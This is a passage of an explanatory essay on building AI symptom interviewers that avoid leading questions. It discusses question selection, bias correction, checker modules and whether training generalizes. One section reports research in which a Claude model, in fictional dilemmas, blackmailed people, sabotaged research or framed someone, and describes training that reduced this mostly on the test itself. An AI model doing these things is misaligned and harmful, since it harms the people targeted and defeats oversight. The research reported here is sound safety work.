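2. They drew up a fixed bank of questions based on the 30 most common skills. Each question in effect asks people how they would describe themselves if they also had a certain skill, such as event planning.
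3. One small program, the predictor, read a person's summaries and estimated the probability that they had the skill of interest, which was leadership. It learned by comparing its estimates with the right answers.
4. Another small program, the selector, chose the next question from the bank. It earned more reward for questions that were likely to make the predictor certain.
5. After every 32 conversations, the researchers checked whether the predictor's errors were related to personality, and corrected its estimates if they were.

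The selector's reward was 2 × |p − 0.5|, where p is the predictor's estimate after a few more simulated questions. An estimate of 0.5 gets a reward of 0, and an estimate of 0.1 or 0.9 gets 0.8. Du and colleagues chose to reward certainty because it gives the selector feedback on each question, whereas the final error is known only at the end. But a confident mistake gets the same reward as a confident correct answer, so the method relies on the predictor to learn which answers are right.

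The personality check used the five traits that psychologists call the Big Five, such as extraversion and agreeableness, which another program scored from the text. For each trait, the average of

trait score × (estimate − truth)

had to stay within 0.01 of zero. Suppose half of the people score 1 for extraversion and the other half score 0. If the predictor overestimates the extraverts by 0.2 and gets everyone else right, the average is 0.1, ten times the limit. The correction would then lower the estimates of people who sound extraverted.

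In the trial run, the selector read each simulated person's initial summary, then asked them two questions. The correction reduced measured bias from 0.048 to 0.002 and raised accuracy from 93.7% to 100%. Only a fifth of the simulated people had the leadership skill, so a program that always answered "no" would have been 80% accurate.

Perfect accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers treated each profile as the truth about the person, and people write their own profiles. A modest manager who leaves leadership off her profile would count as lacking it, which is the problem the system is meant to solve. The researchers also tested the system only on simulated people, who always answered truthfully. They didn't compare the selector with questions chosen at random, so we don't know how much the choice of questions helped.

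The correction also changes only the estimate, not the person's answers. A symptom interviewer could use the same method to raise the scores of patients who understate their symptoms, provided it had diaries or other records to learn from. But a doctor reading the transcript would still see the understated answers, such as a patient's remark that her back is a bit of a nuisance.

The fixed bank of questions may be the easiest part to adopt. No user gets a question that a language model wrote, and anyone can inspect the whole bank in advance. Fixed questions also make the certainty reward safer. A chatbot that wrote its own questions could become more certain by asking leading ones, which tend to produce clear answers.

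### Remedies that leave the model alone

Some remedies need no training. Guven and colleagues, who compared AI and human interviewers in Copenhagen, let their AI write follow-up questions but not main ones, so that the researchers could justify the core of every interview. The AI could, however, reword a main question to fit earlier answers. On the first day it still repeated questions and once produced long passages unrelated to the interview, so the researchers discarded that day's four AI interviews and revised the system. The AI later asked over twice as many questions as the human interviewers, so a symptom interviewer would also need a limit on follow-ups for each topic.

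A program can also check each question before the person sees it. For *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) built an interviewer in which one part wrote the messages and another checked that each was on topic and contained exactly one question. A third part checked whether each topic had received enough attention. An early version without these checks drifted and skipped follow-ups, but the checked version completed every pilot interview. A clinic could add a check for questions that assume a symptom the patient hasn't mentioned, which would block "How bad do the headaches get?" but allow "Do you get headaches?" This check is untested, but it seems more dependable than telling the model not to ask leading questions, an instruction that has had mixed results.

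Acknowledgments are simpler still. The chatbot can say "Thank you, I've noted that" after either a yes or a no, so that it rewards neither. In the Delft experiment, people were about as willing to answer a chatbot that gave plain acknowledgments as an empathetic one, but they never had to give the answers.

The same study by Li, Xiao and Li tested the effect of letting people edit their interview transcripts. A chatbot questioned 188 people about using AI in job interviews. Some could not edit the transcript, some could edit it freely, and some had help from an AI that highlighted identifying details and suggested replacements, such as "young adult" for "18 years old". The AI's help significantly reduced identifying information, and the answers stayed about as relevant and clear. People who edited without help sometimes disclosed new information.

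The study measured privacy and did not check whether the edited answers were more accurate. Some of its edits would be a bad idea in medicine, since a doctor needs to know that a patient is 18. But a symptom interviewer could use the same kind of highlighting to mark every symptom it brought up before the patient did, and ask the patient to look at those again.

Patients might still approve the highlighted symptoms without much thought, as people did with the NORC chatbot's categories. Those who have come to believe a chatbot's suggestion won't see anything to correct. Asking everyone to type how often each symptom occurs would at least require more than a click.

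### Whether the training would carry over to new topics

An interviewer that learns to ask neutrally about headaches may still ask leading questions about drinking. The best evidence on whether such training carries over to other topics comes from research into much more dramatic misbehaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model took such actions 22% of the time.

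Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well reduced its rate of misbehaviour on the test only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%. However, training on these dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, so the improvement was largely limited to the test.

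Training on quite different examples, in which a user faces an ethical problem and the AI gives careful advice, worked as well on the dilemmas and better on the audits. About a 28th as much of this material was enough to match the best result from the dilemmas. The quality of the advice mattered a lot, because the misbehaviour rate rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's principles. Training another model on documents about those principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

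For an interviewer, the equivalent of advice would be conversations in which the model helps a trainee nurse reword a question and explains why "No chest pain, I hope?" might lead a patient to hide a problem. The equivalent of the documents would be texts on how interviewers bias answers. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on documents first can change what it learns from later examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values after being trained on different documents. An interviewer first trained on texts about false reports might therefore learn accuracy, and not just style, from examples of neutral questions.

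This is far from certain to work, because blackmail is a rare and obvious choice, while a slight slant can enter any question without the model deliberating. Anthropic's own experience is also a reason for caution. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

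A developer can test whether the training carries over to new topics by leaving some topics out. Suppose the interviewer trains on sleep, headaches and back pain, and its share of leading questions on those topics falls from 10% to 1%. If the share also falls to about 1% for alcohol and low mood, which were left out, the training has carried over. If it falls only to 8%, the model has mostly learned to avoid leading questions on the topics it trained on. The developer should test whole interviews, because GPT-4 wrote good single questions for child witnesses but didn't keep doing so in conversation.

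The test should also vary the patient's mood. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, one untrained model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. An interviewer that did this whenever a patient sounded upset would miss much of the patient's history.

A developer who trains an interviewer with one method of scoring leading questions needs a different method, and preferably real patients' diaries, to test whether the interviewer has improved. Results on the audit used for training would be weak evidence of improvement, for the same reason that Claude's good behaviour in familiar dilemmas was weak evidence.

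### What a colder interviewer might miss

Training an interviewer to bias people less could also lead them to leave out true information. People seem to say more when they don't feel judged, and some of what they add is true. In Detroit, women who had not finished high school left out fewer of their recorded conditions when the interviewer praised their answers. In the Dutch project, answers also tended to be less complete when interviewers used the formal style.

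The cold models made fewer mistakes than the warm ones, but they only had to answer questions correctly. An interviewer also needs the patient to keep talking, so this result doesn't answer the objection. No one seems to have measured what people disclose to a model trained to be cold.

A poorly chosen reward would make the problem worse. Suppose a third interviewer is so curt that the patient with five symptoms reports only two, both true. A developer who penalises false reports but ignores missed ones would rate this interviewer as highly as Interviewer A, who got four true reports. An interviewer that asked nothing would score the same. If the developer also gives a point for each true report, the curt interviewer gets 2 points and A gets 4, so the reward discourages curtness as well as suggestion.

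It may also be possible to make a model warm without making it agreeable. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that all four models tested became safer, and their wording warmer, when trained to be less agreeable. Safety there concerned harmful requests, which are very different from a patient's exaggerations. Shi and colleagues tried training a model to match its tone to the task, replying firmly where users wanted agreement and warmly where they wanted support. This raised one model's resistance to users' opinions from about 4% to 10%, so it still agreed about nine times out of ten.

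Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists talking to clients. For a symptom interviewer, an example might be "That sounds hard. You mentioned two headaches earlier, so is it two a month, or more than that?" The sympathy doesn't depend on how many headaches the patient has, and the question lets the patient correct either figure.

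A single manner may still not suit everyone, since praise seemed to help some of the Detroit women and hinder others. A developer could reward an interviewer for adapting its warmth to each patient. But two patients with the same symptoms might then get different scores because the interviewer was warmer to one of them, and their doctor couldn't easily tell.
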